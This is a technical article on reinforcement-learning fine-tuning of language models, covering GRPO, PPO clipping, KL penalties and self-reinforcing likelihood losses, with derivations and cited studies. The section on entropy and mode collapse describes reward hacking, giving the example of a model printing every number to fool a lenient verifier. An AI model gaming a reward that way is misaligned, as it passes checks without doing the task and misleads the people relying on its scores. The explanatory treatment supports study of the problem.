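# Self-reinforcing auxiliary losses in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models

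## Clipped policy-gradient training and the losses added to it

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model. The model writes answers to prompts, a program or a second model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers use it to fit chatbots to human preferences and to make models better at mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer.

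Some training recipes combine the reward objective with an auxiliary likelihood loss, which raises the log-probability of chosen text. If people wrote the text, the loss trains the model toward an outside standard. If the text is the model's own rewarded output, the loss makes that output more likely to be sampled, rewarded and reinforced again. This loop could make the model's outputs less varied or amplify flaws that the scoring missed. Few experiments isolate the added loss, so much of the evidence comes from related set-ups that train only on correct answers or use ordinary reinforcement learning without it.

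### One training step on a maths problem

In reinforcement learning terms, a language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Suppose the model is trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced, and the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" The model writes eight answers, and a verifier, here a short program, gives each one a reward of 1 if its final number is 408 and 0 otherwise. Say two answers are right.

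GRPO then works out an advantage for each answer, meaning how much better it did than its group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and $G$ the number of answers. The mean here is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, including any false start that the model later corrected. The optimiser raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the rest.

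Rare successes count for more under this rule. If six of the eight answers had been right, each right answer would have received an advantage of only +0.58. If all eight had been right, or all wrong, every advantage would have been zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant that discards such groups. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question, on about 144,000 questions, and scored them with a learned reward model. Their 7-billion-parameter model improved from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

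### The clipped objective

GRPO takes its update rule from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO normally gets its advantages from a value model, a second network that predicts future reward. GRPO replaces that network with the group average but keeps the clipped objective, which the optimiser maximises:

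$$J_{\text{clip}}(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token }t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token }t)}$$

$\theta$ is the model's current weights, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with those weights, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced the samples. Each policy gives token $t$ a probability given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The ratio $\rho_t$ starts at 1 and measures how much the token's probability has changed since sampling. $\hat A_t$ is the advantage, and $\hat{\mathbb E}_t$ averages over the tokens in the batch. The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2.

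The minimum makes the clip one-sided, as the cases show:

| Advantage | Ratio | Term in the objective | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | below $1+\epsilon$ | $\rho_t\hat A_t$ | probability rises |
| positive | $1+\epsilon$ or more | $(1+\epsilon)\hat A_t$ | gradient is zero |
| negative | above $1-\epsilon$ | $\rho_t\hat A_t$ | probability falls |
| negative | $1-\epsilon$ or less | $(1-\epsilon)\hat A_t$ | gradient is zero |

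Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when it was sampled. The clipped loss raises that probability until it reaches 0.12 if the answer was right, or lowers it until it reaches 0.08 if the answer was wrong. If other updates have lowered the probability to, say, 0.07 even though the token's advantage is positive, the gradient remains nonzero and can raise it again.

Clipping made a large difference in the original tests on seven simulated robotics tasks. Schulman and colleagues measured a score of 0.82 with $\epsilon=0.2$ and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1.

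But the clip limits how much a token's probability can change per batch without limiting the total change over many batches. Each new batch resets the ratio to 1, so a token whose probability rises by the full 20% every time goes from 0.10 to about 0.62 in ten batches. If the optimiser takes only one step per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*, every ratio equals 1 when the gradient is computed, so the clip has no effect.

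The zero-gradient cases can also do harm. In *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models with low-precision 8-bit arithmetic, using ordinary reinforcement learning with no added loss. Rounding noise pushed the ratios of many bad tokens below $1-\epsilon$ too early, which removed the gradient that should have made those tokens less likely. Garbled answers became more common, although only 6.64% of them had a positive advantage. Lowering $1-\epsilon$ from 0.8 to 0.6 stopped the garbling but also reduced the training reward.

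Several recent recipes widen only the upper clipping bound. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 per batch, while a token with probability 0.90 never reaches its upper limit of 1.08, so the symmetric clip restricts increases most for rare tokens.

### The KL penalty

The reward is at best a proxy for what its designers want, which is why Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argues that the optimisation needs regularising. The usual regulariser is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. GRPO subtracts it inside the objective:

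$$J_{\text{GRPO}}=\mathbb E\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big(\min(\cdots)-\beta\,D_{i,t}\Big)\right],\qquad D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

The $\min(\cdots)$ is the clipped term from above, $|o_i|$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. $D_{i,t}$ is zero where the two models give a token the same probability, 0.19 where the trained model has doubled the token's probability, and 0.31 where it has halved it. Shao and colleagues set the weight $\beta$ to 0.04.

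PPO's original penalty measured distance from the previous policy. Padula and Soemers (2024) explain in *Exploring RL-based LLM Training for Formal Language Tasks with Programmed Rewards* that language-model trainers measure it from the initial policy because a policy that moves far from ordinary text can get undeserved reward for samples unlike those the reward model was trained on. When they removed the penalty from a task of writing positive film reviews, reward rose faster and ended higher, but they could not rule out that the writing had got worse.

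*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) points out that once clipping has zeroed the policy gradient on a token with a negative advantage, only the KL penalty still acts directly on that token's probability, and it mostly pushes the probability back up.

Papers now differ on whether to include the KL penalty. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) keeps it in its statement of GRPO. *Reasoning Curriculum* and *AgentMath* (2025) drop it to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also leaves it out. Without the penalty, no term in the clipped objective depends on the starting model. Even with it, the reference model may change, because the iterative form of GRPO replaces the reference with the current policy at the start of each round.

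### Adding a likelihood term

Writing the clipped loss as $L_{\text{clip}}=-J_{\text{clip}}$ (with any KL penalty included), the general form of the methods at issue is

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{clip}}+\lambda L_{\text{NLL}},\qquad L_{\text{NLL}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{y\in\mathcal T}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $\mathcal T$ is the chosen text, $N$ its number of tokens, $x$ the prompt for each piece of text, and $\lambda$ the weight of the added loss. NLL stands for negative log-likelihood, which a model also minimises in pretraining. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) covers the case where $\mathcal T$ holds the sampled responses that earned a reward of 1. The added loss has no ratio or clip, so it keeps raising a token's probability after the clipped loss has stopped.

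The chosen text comes from four places:

- Pretraining data, the general text on which the model first learned language.
- Demonstrations, meaning good answers that people or another model wrote.
- The model's own successes, that is, sampled responses that a verifier marked correct. *VAPO* (2025), a ByteDance recipe for mathematical reasoning, adds a loss of this kind to PPO.
- The model as its own teacher, in which case the target is often a whole distribution over next tokens.

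*Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) uses a model as its own teacher. Its method, ELGO, trains a looped model, which passes its input through the same layers several times. ELGO builds the teacher by extrapolating from the predictions that an earlier copy of the model makes at successive loops, and it gives each sampled token a bonus for agreeing with the teacher. The extra signal is therefore a per-token reward and departs from the plain likelihood formula, though the target still comes from the model. ELGO beat GRPO by an average of 1.88 points over five benchmarks, in a test of one 1.4-billion-parameter model trained for 100 updates.

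Mixed objectives are older than PPO, and the first ones used human-written text. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) added the likelihood of reference translations, at a weight of 0.017, to an expected-reward objective to stabilise training. Refining their English–French models this way raised BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with reference translations, from 40.35 to 41.16, while human ratings went from 4.46 to 4.44 out of 6. This comparison tests the whole refinement and doesn't isolate the effect of the added loss. Paulus and colleagues (2017) isolated that effect in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. Their summariser scored 41.16 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a human summary, when trained on reward alone, and 39.87 when the likelihood of human summaries was added. However, raters scored its readability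 at 4.18 out of 10 with reward alone and 7.04 with the added loss.

### The suspected loop

Human reference text stays the same whatever the model writes. A model's own successes do not, and the suspicion about them runs in four steps:

1. Sample. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and its most probable kinds of answer turn up most often.
2. Select. The verifier marks some of them correct, and the training program puts those into $\mathcal T$.
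3. Reinforce. The clipped loss raises the probability of the selected answers, and the added loss raises it further.
4. Sample again. The updated model produces the same kinds of answer more often, so the next selection contains more of them.

Most of this loop exists without the added loss. *CGL* (2026) derives that plain GRPO updates each token's score in proportion to the token's current probability times its advantage, and describes this mechanism as self-reinforcing. An experiment that finds narrowing in a model trained with both losses therefore cannot show that the added loss caused it without also including a run with the clipped loss alone.

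### Entropy, pass@k, mode collapse and reward hacking

Entropy, $H=-\sum_a p_a\log p_a$, measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. Entropy collapse is a fall to near zero across the whole policy, which is common but not certain under ordinary GRPO. In *Beyond the Last Loop*, the entropy of the model's first loop barely moved under GRPO, from 1.680 to 1.696 nats. Under a variant that spread the reward over all loops, it fell from 1.684 to 0.382, and training accuracy was lower (0.610 against 0.683). Low entropy can also mean misplaced confidence. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* found that GRPO-trained models became more confident in their wrong answers as well as their right ones.

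Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Suppose model A solves each of ten problems with probability 0.3 per attempt, so its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@16 is above 99%. Model B always solves four of the problems and never solves the other six, so it scores 40% on both. Going from A to B raises pass@1 by 10 points but lowers pass@16 by almost 60. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that GRPO can produce this pattern relative to the model it started from.

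Mode collapse is the concentration of the policy on a few responses when others are equally good. For example, a model asked for an even number from 1 to 10 has collapsed if it used to give each of the five right answers equally often and now always replies "4". Its accuracy is 100% before and after. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves that the plain reward objective has the same value for both policies. It also reports a toy experiment with three correct outputs, in which GRPO with no KL penalty and no added loss concentrated probability on whichever output was most likely at the start. Entropy is only a rough guide to mode collapse, because a model may vary its wording token by token and still use the same method of solution every time. Low entropy can also be appropriate, as when a model puts all the probability on 408 as the final number for 17 ×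 24.

Reward hacking occurs when measured reward rises without an improvement in the quality it was meant to measure. If the verifier accepts any response that contains the number 408, a model can earn full marks by printing every number from 1 to 1,000. Similarly, one summary from Paulus and colleagues' reward-only model contained the fragments "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." but scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 44.00 for the mixed model's version.

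Collapse and reward hacking can occur separately. The model that always replies "4" has collapsed, but it isn't hacking the reward, since 4 is a right answer. The number-printing model is hacking the reward, but its outputs can still vary if it shuffles its list and rewords its introduction each time. Reward is high in both cases, so the training curve doesn't distinguish them. Sampling repeatedly and comparing the correct answers with each other reveals collapse. Detecting hacking requires a stricter verifier or a human reader, because pass@k relies on the same verifier that the number-printing model already fools, and so gives that model a perfect score.

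## How an added likelihood term changes the gradient

A likelihood loss pulls a model toward the distribution its text came from. Suppose the text is a fixed set of samples from some distribution $q$ over answers. The expected loss then splits into two parts:

$$-\mathbb E_{y\sim q}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=H(q)+D_{\text{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

Training can't change $H(q)$, the entropy of $q$, so lowering the loss means lowering the KL divergence, which reaches zero only when the policy equals $q$. *Bridging Supervised Learning and Reinforcement Learning in Math Reasoning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) starts from this identity.

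### The filtered policy

When the text is the model's own correct answers, Bayes' rule gives $q$. Let $r(y)$ be 1 if the verifier accepts answer $y$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy that wrote the answers. Then

$$\pi^+(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,r(y)}{p},\qquad p=\sum_y\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,r(y)$$

$p$ is the success probability on the prompt, and $\pi^+$ is the filtered policy: delete the rejected answers and divide the rest by $p$ so that they sum to 1. Take a prompt with four possible answers and $p=0.20$:

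| Answer | Verdict | Old policy | Filtered policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| B | correct | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| C | wrong | 0.50 | 0 |
| D | wrong | 0.30 | 0 |

Answer A was three times as likely as B before filtering and is still three times as likely afterwards. A perfect fit to the filtered policy removes the answers the verifier rejects without changing the relative odds of those it accepts, so any loss of variety must come from something else, such as sampling noise that builds up over repeated rounds. Only the verifier's verdict matters here, so B's probability would still rise fivefold if B were a wrong answer that the verifier had accepted by mistake.

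The divergence from the filtered policy $\pi^+$ to the old policy is exactly $\log(1/p)$. This is 2.30 nats for a prompt with $p=0.1$ and 0.22 nats for one with $p=0.8$, so the model must move much further to match $\pi^+$ on hard prompts. If the old policy is always correct, the two policies are identical and the divergence is zero.

All of this assumes unlimited samples and a model flexible enough to fit them. A real batch might hold three correct answers to a prompt, each hundreds of tokens long. The distribution that minimises the loss on those three answers gives each a probability of one third and every other answer zero, including correct answers that weren't sampled. A few small gradient steps leave the model far from that distribution. The filtered policy is best read as showing the direction in which the loss moves the model, averaged over many samples.

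### From the gradient of p to the gradient of log p

The direction can be worked out exactly for one prompt and fresh samples. Write $S(y)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the change in the weights that raises the log-probability of answer $y$ fastest, usually called the score. Since $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi$,

$$\mathbb E\big[r(y)\,S(y)\big]=\sum_y r(y)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_y r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta p$$

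So adding up the scores of the correct answers and dividing by the total number of answers gives, on average, the gradient of $p$. REINFORCE, the 1992 algorithm that PPO and GRPO build on, uses this update.

A likelihood loss on the correct answers adds up the same scores but divides by the number of correct answers. Its expected push is the average score given success:

$$\mathbb E\big[S(y)\mid r(y)=1\big]=\frac{\mathbb E[r(y)\,S(y)]}{p}=\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p}=\nabla_\theta\log p$$

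Davis and Recht (2025) prove this in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also proves it and bases a training method, MaxRL, on the result. *RL2ML* (2026) writes both gradients as $\nabla p$ times a weight, which is 1 for reinforcement learning and $1/p$ for maximum likelihood. Under maximum likelihood, a prompt with $p=0.1$ gets a weight of 10 and a prompt with $p=0.8$ gets 1.25.

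These weights multiply $\nabla p$, which is itself small when $p$ is near 0 or 1. In a simple model with one parameter $s$, the success probability is $p=1/(1+e^{-s})$ and $\nabla p=p(1-p)$. The plain reinforcement learning gradient is then 0.09 on the hard prompt and 0.16 on the easy one. The gradient of $\log p$ is $1-p$, which is 0.9 on the hard prompt and 0.2 on the easy one, so dividing by the number of correct answers reverses which prompt has the larger gradient.

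Davis and Recht show that the expected gradient is exactly $\nabla\log p$ if the trainer keeps sampling each prompt until it has a set number of correct answers. Most recipes instead draw a fixed number $G$ of answers per prompt, and a prompt with no correct answer contributes nothing. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proves that the weight on $\nabla p$ is then $\big(1-(1-p)^G\big)/p$, which approaches $1/p$ as $G$ grows and never exceeds $G$.

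| Success probability | Plain reinforcement learning | GRPO | Average over correct answers, $G=16$ | Exact $\log p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.98 | 1 | 7.1 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

The weight in the GRPO column, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. Davis and Recht identify the matching objective as $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. GRPO therefore already favours hard prompts, though less than $\log p$ does, and unlike $\log p$ it also favours prompts that the model nearly always gets right. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) cautions that the objective implied by GRPO's advantages describes training on fresh samples and differs from the clipped objective that the optimiser works on once it reuses a batch.

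Another way to read the weight is through pass@k. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac1k\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k$$

Plain reinforcement learning keeps only the first term of this sum, and averaging over the correct answers among $G$ samples keeps the first $G$ terms. The later terms reward a model for having some chance of success on a prompt, which is why rare successes get so much weight.

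Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer $\log p$, or any other rescaling, to $p$ itself. On a single prompt, maximizing any increasing function of $p$ is the same problem, and for a flexible enough model, all these functions share the same optimum, in which every answer is correct. They also doubt that "maximum likelihood" is the right name when a prompt has several correct answers, since the objective then resembles a classification task that accepts many labels.

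The experiments in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* suggest that the rescaling matters before training approaches that optimum. Two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, were each trained with MaxRL and, separately, with GRPO on about 50,000 maths prompts. On four benchmarks per model, MaxRL improved pass@k over both the base model and the GRPO model in seven of the eight cases. Because MaxRL replaces GRPO's objective, these results test the $\log p$ weighting but provide little evidence about adding a separate loss to the clipped one.

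MaxRL uses wrong answers as well as correct ones. Suppose two answers in a group of eight are correct. A pure likelihood loss on that prompt gives each correct answer a weight of 4 ($1/0.25$) and each wrong answer a weight of 0. MaxRL subtracts 1 from all eight weights, which leaves +3 and −1. The gradient of an answer's log-probability has an expected value of zero over all answers, so the subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged, apart from a small effect of skipping groups with no correct answers. The subtraction usually reduces noise in the gradient, and it directly lowers the probability of wrong answers. GRPO's advantages for the same group, +1.73 and −0.58, have the same three-to-one ratio.

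### The two losses token by token

The weights of 10 and 1.25 apply only if the trainer divides the loss separately for each prompt. The positive-example loss in *VAPO* pools the correct answers from the whole batch and divides once, by their total number of tokens, so a prompt with eight correct answers contributes eight times as many terms as a prompt with one. With equal answer lengths and a large batch, every prompt's $\nabla p$ gets the same weight, one divided by the batch's average success rate, and this weight is larger when the batch is harder. For a batch made up equally of prompts with $p=0.1$ and $p=0.8$, the weight is $1/0.45$, or about 2.2, for both.

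The same effect shows up in individual tokens. VAPO averages its clipped loss over all $N_{\text{all}}$ tokens in the batch and its likelihood loss over the $N_+$ tokens that belong to correct answers. The gradient of a ratio is $\nabla\rho_t=\rho_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, so the combined push on one token of a correct answer is

$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{all}}}\left(c_t\,\rho_t\,\hat A_t+\lambda\,\frac{N_{\text{all}}}{N_+}\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\text{token }t)$$

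Here $\lambda$ is the weight of the added loss, and $c_t$ is 1 where the clip lets the gradient through and 0 where it doesn't. The added loss behaves like a bonus of $\lambda N_{\text{all}}/N_+$ on the advantage of tokens in correct answers only, and the clip never removes this bonus.

With $\lambda=0.1$, the weight VAPO uses, the size of the bonus depends heavily on the model's success rate. The numbers here are calculated for illustration and don't come from a training run. The right-hand column assumes that every prompt has the same success rate and every answer has the same length.

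| Share of tokens in correct answers | Bonus at $\lambda=0.1$ | GRPO advantage of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 98% | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0 |

The added loss divides a fixed total weight of $\lambda$ among the correct tokens, so the bonus per token grows as correct tokens become rarer. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the bonus is small at a 50% success rate but reaches 5 at 2%. This is still less than the original signal from GRPO's advantages. In PPO with a value model, however, no advantage can exceed 1 if rewards and predicted rewards both lie between 0 and 1 and nothing rescales the advantages, so a bonus of 5 would be much larger than the original signal.

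Answer length also affects the bonus, because the averages are taken over tokens. If a quarter of the answers are correct but are half as long as the wrong ones, they contain only 14% of the tokens, and the bonus is 0.7 instead of 0.4. The original form of GRPO averages within each answer first, so the bonus also grows with the length of the answer that contains the token.

A large bonus can make the gradient larger without changing its direction. If the samples are fresh, the answers have equal lengths, and the advantage is the reward minus the prompt's success probability, the clipped loss pushes along $\nabla p$ on average. The bonus does too, because its expected contribution is the bonus times $\mathbb E[r(y)S(y)]$, which equals $\nabla p$. The sum is the ordinary policy gradient multiplied by $1+\lambda N_{\text{all}}/N_+$, which is 6 in the 2% case and 1.2 in the 50% case. *VAPO* trains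 with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so much of that factor would cancel if the success rate stayed steady.

Under those assumptions, adding the loss has nearly the same effect as changing the step size. The effects differ when the assumptions fail. This happens in small batches, where the added loss can be far from its average, on tokens whose advantages differ from the assessment of the whole answer, and on reused samples, where clipping can take effect.

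The second case arises in PPO because the value model can give individual tokens in a correct answer a negative advantage. For example, if a solution begins with a false start, corrects itself and ends with the right number, the false start might have an advantage of −0.3. At a 50% success rate, the bonus of 0.2 shrinks this to −0.1, but at 2% the bonus of 5 turns it into +4.7, so the optimiser reinforces the mistake in that answer. With many samples, correct answers without the false start would outweigh this by raising the probability of other tokens at the same point, but a batch with one correct answer has no others to do so. Under GRPO the sign can't flip, because every token of a correct answer already has an advantage of zero or more.

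### A token past the clip

Take a token in a correct answer that had probability 0.10 when the model wrote it, with an advantage of +1. The upper clip is 0.28, as in VAPO, so the clipped loss stops raising the token at a ratio of 1.28, or a probability of 0.128. Half the batch's tokens are in correct answers, so the bonus is 0.2. Leaving out the common factor $1/N_{\text{all}}$, the pushes on the token's log-probability are:

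| Ratio | Probability | Clipped loss | Likelihood loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.1 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

At a probability ratio of 1.1, both losses raise the token's probability, but at 1.4 only the likelihood loss does. The ratio can reach 1.4 because one optimiser step may overshoot the clipping boundary, because updates to other tokens change the same weights, or because the likelihood loss itself pushed the ratio past the boundary.

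The remaining push stops, at least on average, when the token's probability reaches its value under the filtered policy. By Bayes' rule, that value is the token's old probability multiplied by the chance of success after the token and divided by the chance of success before it. If writing the token raises the model's chance of a correct answer from 0.5 to 0.6, the target ratio of new to old probability is 1.2. This is inside the clip, so both losses have the same stopping point. If the token is a key insight that raises the chance from 0.2 to 0.5, the target ratio is 2.5. The clipped loss allows a ratio of only 1.28 in one batch, while the likelihood loss keeps pushing toward 2.5.

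How much this matters depends on how many tokens reach the clip boundary and how many steps the optimiser takes on each set of samples. If it takes only one, the clip has no effect and there is no extra push. *VAPO* draws 16 answers to each of 512 prompts and uses mini-batches of 512. If the mini-batch size counts answers, the optimiser takes 16 steps on each set of samples, and after the first step the samples come from a slightly older version of the model.

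*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) treats the clip as a secondary detail, on the grounds that it limits the size of an update and preserves its direction. That is reasonable for the clipped loss alone. When a likelihood loss is added, the clip also determines which of the two losses acts on a token, and it no longer limits the size of the update for tokens past the boundary.

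### When every answer is correct

When all the answers to a prompt are correct, GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero, so its clipped loss contributes no gradient. The positive-example loss still includes all these answers, so it is the only reward-related loss acting on them. With PPO, the clipped loss's gradient shrinks on such a prompt only to the extent that the value model has learned to predict success.

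If the model can no longer fail on the prompt, the average push on fresh samples is zero. The score of an answer averages to

$$\mathbb E\big[S(y)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

because the probabilities always sum to 1. Raising one answer must lower the others, and sampling each answer in proportion to its probability makes the pushes cancel. If the model can still fail but happened not to this time, a small useful push toward success remains, since $\nabla\log p$ isn't quite zero.

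The cancellation is usually incomplete in a single batch. Suppose the model has two correct ways to phrase an answer and uses each half the time. Eight samples split evenly in only 27% of batches. If five use the first phrasing and three the second, the likelihood loss pushes up the first phrasing's logit (the raw number from which the model computes a probability) by $5/8-1/2=0.125$, even though the verifier scores both phrasings equally. The next batch may well push the other way, but it starts from a policy that is now slightly more likely to use the first phrasing.

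Dividing by the number of tokens adds a small bias to this noise. A batch with more short answers has fewer tokens, so each token gets a larger share of the weight. Short correct answers therefore gain slightly on long ones on average, even when both are always correct. The effect shrinks as the batch grows.

When samples are reused, the policy has changed since $\pi_{\text{old}}$ generated the answers. On prompts that the model has already solved, the added likelihood loss then pulls the policy back toward $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy of a few steps ago. Its average push reduces $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, the divergence that PPO's original KL penalty measures. For example, if updates from other prompts have moved the two phrasings from 50–50 to 60–40, the loss pushes the first one back down with strength $0.5-0.6=-0.1$. On prompts with some failures, the loss pulls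 toward the filtered version of that earlier policy.

Sampling error shifts the anchor. If the sample has five answers of one kind and three of the other, the anchor holds the policy at 62.5–37.5 instead of the true 50–50. The anchor also changes with every new batch, so it slows the policy's drift within a batch but, unlike a penalty against a frozen reference model, does not tie the model to its starting point.

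### The positive and negative halves of the clipped loss

Much of what an added likelihood loss does is already present inside the clipped loss. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, split the loss of PPO or GRPO by the sign of the advantage:

$$L_{\text{clip}}=L^++L^-$$

The clipped part of the loss, which excludes any separate KL penalty, splits exactly into $L^+$, from tokens with a positive advantage, and $L^-$, from tokens with a negative one. Tokens with zero advantage contribute nothing. Outside the clipped regions, minimising $L^+$ makes its tokens more likely and minimising $L^-$ makes its tokens less likely.

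For GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards, $L^+$ is close to a positive-example loss. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) shows that, if clipping and division by the standard deviation are ignored, the positive part has the form of an ordinary per-token supervised loss, with the model's successful answers in place of an expert's. The match is weaker for PPO with a value model, where $L^+$ can include promising tokens from failed answers and leave out poor tokens from successful ones.

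Adding a positive-example loss to GRPO therefore enlarges the positive half of the gradient and leaves the negative half unchanged. At a 50% success rate with $\lambda=0.1$, the positive-to-negative ratio on fresh samples rises from 1:1 to 1.2:1. Multiplying the negative half by 0.83 instead would have the same effect, apart from a change in step size.

Wang and colleagues measured what each half contributes during a training run with no added likelihood loss. At checkpoints in the run, they computed whether a step on $L^+$ or on $L^-$ would make the finished model's answers to held-out prompts, which they called endpoints, more or less likely. They did this for PPO, which trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B for general helpfulness, and for GRPO, which trained a Gemma model to call software functions.

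In all three runs, the positive half moved the model toward its final answers and the negative half mostly moved it away. The two nearly cancelled, and their total was slightly negative for PPO and fluctuated around zero for GRPO. Wang and colleagues interpret the negative half as keeping the model exploring, but note that this kind of measurement can't show whether the exploration finds anything better. If they are right, extra weight on the positive half would make a model settle sooner on the answers it currently favours. They did not test that directly, and a model trained with the extra loss would have different endpoints.

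Their modified versions of PPO and GRPO change the balance by multiplying $L^-$ by a factor that varies during training, and these scored higher than the standard methods on every model and task they report. But some of the schedules for this factor weaken $L^-$ and others strengthen it, including one for GRPO that strengthens it as more groups become fully correct. The results therefore support tuning the balance, but they don't show that shifting it toward positive examples, as an added likelihood loss does, is generally better.

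### Negative-aware fine-tuning

The closest proved link between supervised training and GRPO needs the wrong answers too. Negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT), the method that Chen and colleagues propose, rests on the observation that a policy is a mixture of its correct and incorrect parts:

$$\pi_{\text{old}}=p\,\pi^++(1-p)\,\pi^-$$

$\pi^-$ is the distribution that remains after deleting the correct answers. Since $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is known and sampling gives an estimate of $p$, either $\pi^-$ or the filtered policy determines the other, so a trainer could in principle find the filtered policy from wrong answers alone. In the four-answer example, $\pi^-$ gives C a probability of 0.625 and D 0.375. Subtracting $0.8\,\pi^-$ from the old policy and dividing by 0.2 recovers 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B.

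NFT turns this into a loss by training a single model $\pi_\theta$ to be the filtered policy and defining the matching negative policy as $(\pi_{\text{old}}-p\,\pi_\theta)/(1-p)$. Correct answers contribute an ordinary likelihood loss on the model, and wrong answers contribute a likelihood loss on the negative policy. Up to terms that don't affect training, these are

$$\text{correct: }-\log\rho,\qquad\text{wrong: }-\log\frac{1-p\,\rho}{1-p}$$

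where $\rho$ is the ratio of new to old probability. Raising the likelihood of a wrong answer under the negative policy requires lowering it under the model. Chen and colleagues prove that minimising the wrong-answer loss by itself leads to $\pi_\theta=\pi^+$, given unlimited data, unlimited model capacity and a success probability strictly between 0 and 1.

In practice NFT applies the loss to each token, and this version has the same gradient as GRPO under the following conditions:

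- The reward is binary, and the group contains both correct and wrong answers.
- Every ratio equals 1, so the optimiser is taking its first step on fresh samples.
- NFT weights each prompt by $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, with $p$ estimated from the group.
- Neither loss includes a KL penalty or an entropy term.
- The floor that NFT places under the fraction in its wrong-answer loss, to keep the logarithm defined, is no higher than 1.

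This result depends on the prompt weight. With a weight of $1-p$, NFT matches Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant that drops the division by the standard deviation. The theorem shows that GRPO's update is a supervised update on right and wrong answers together, with a particular emphasis on hard prompts. Without the wrong answers, the gradients differ, so the theorem does not justify treating a positive-example loss as another form of GRPO.

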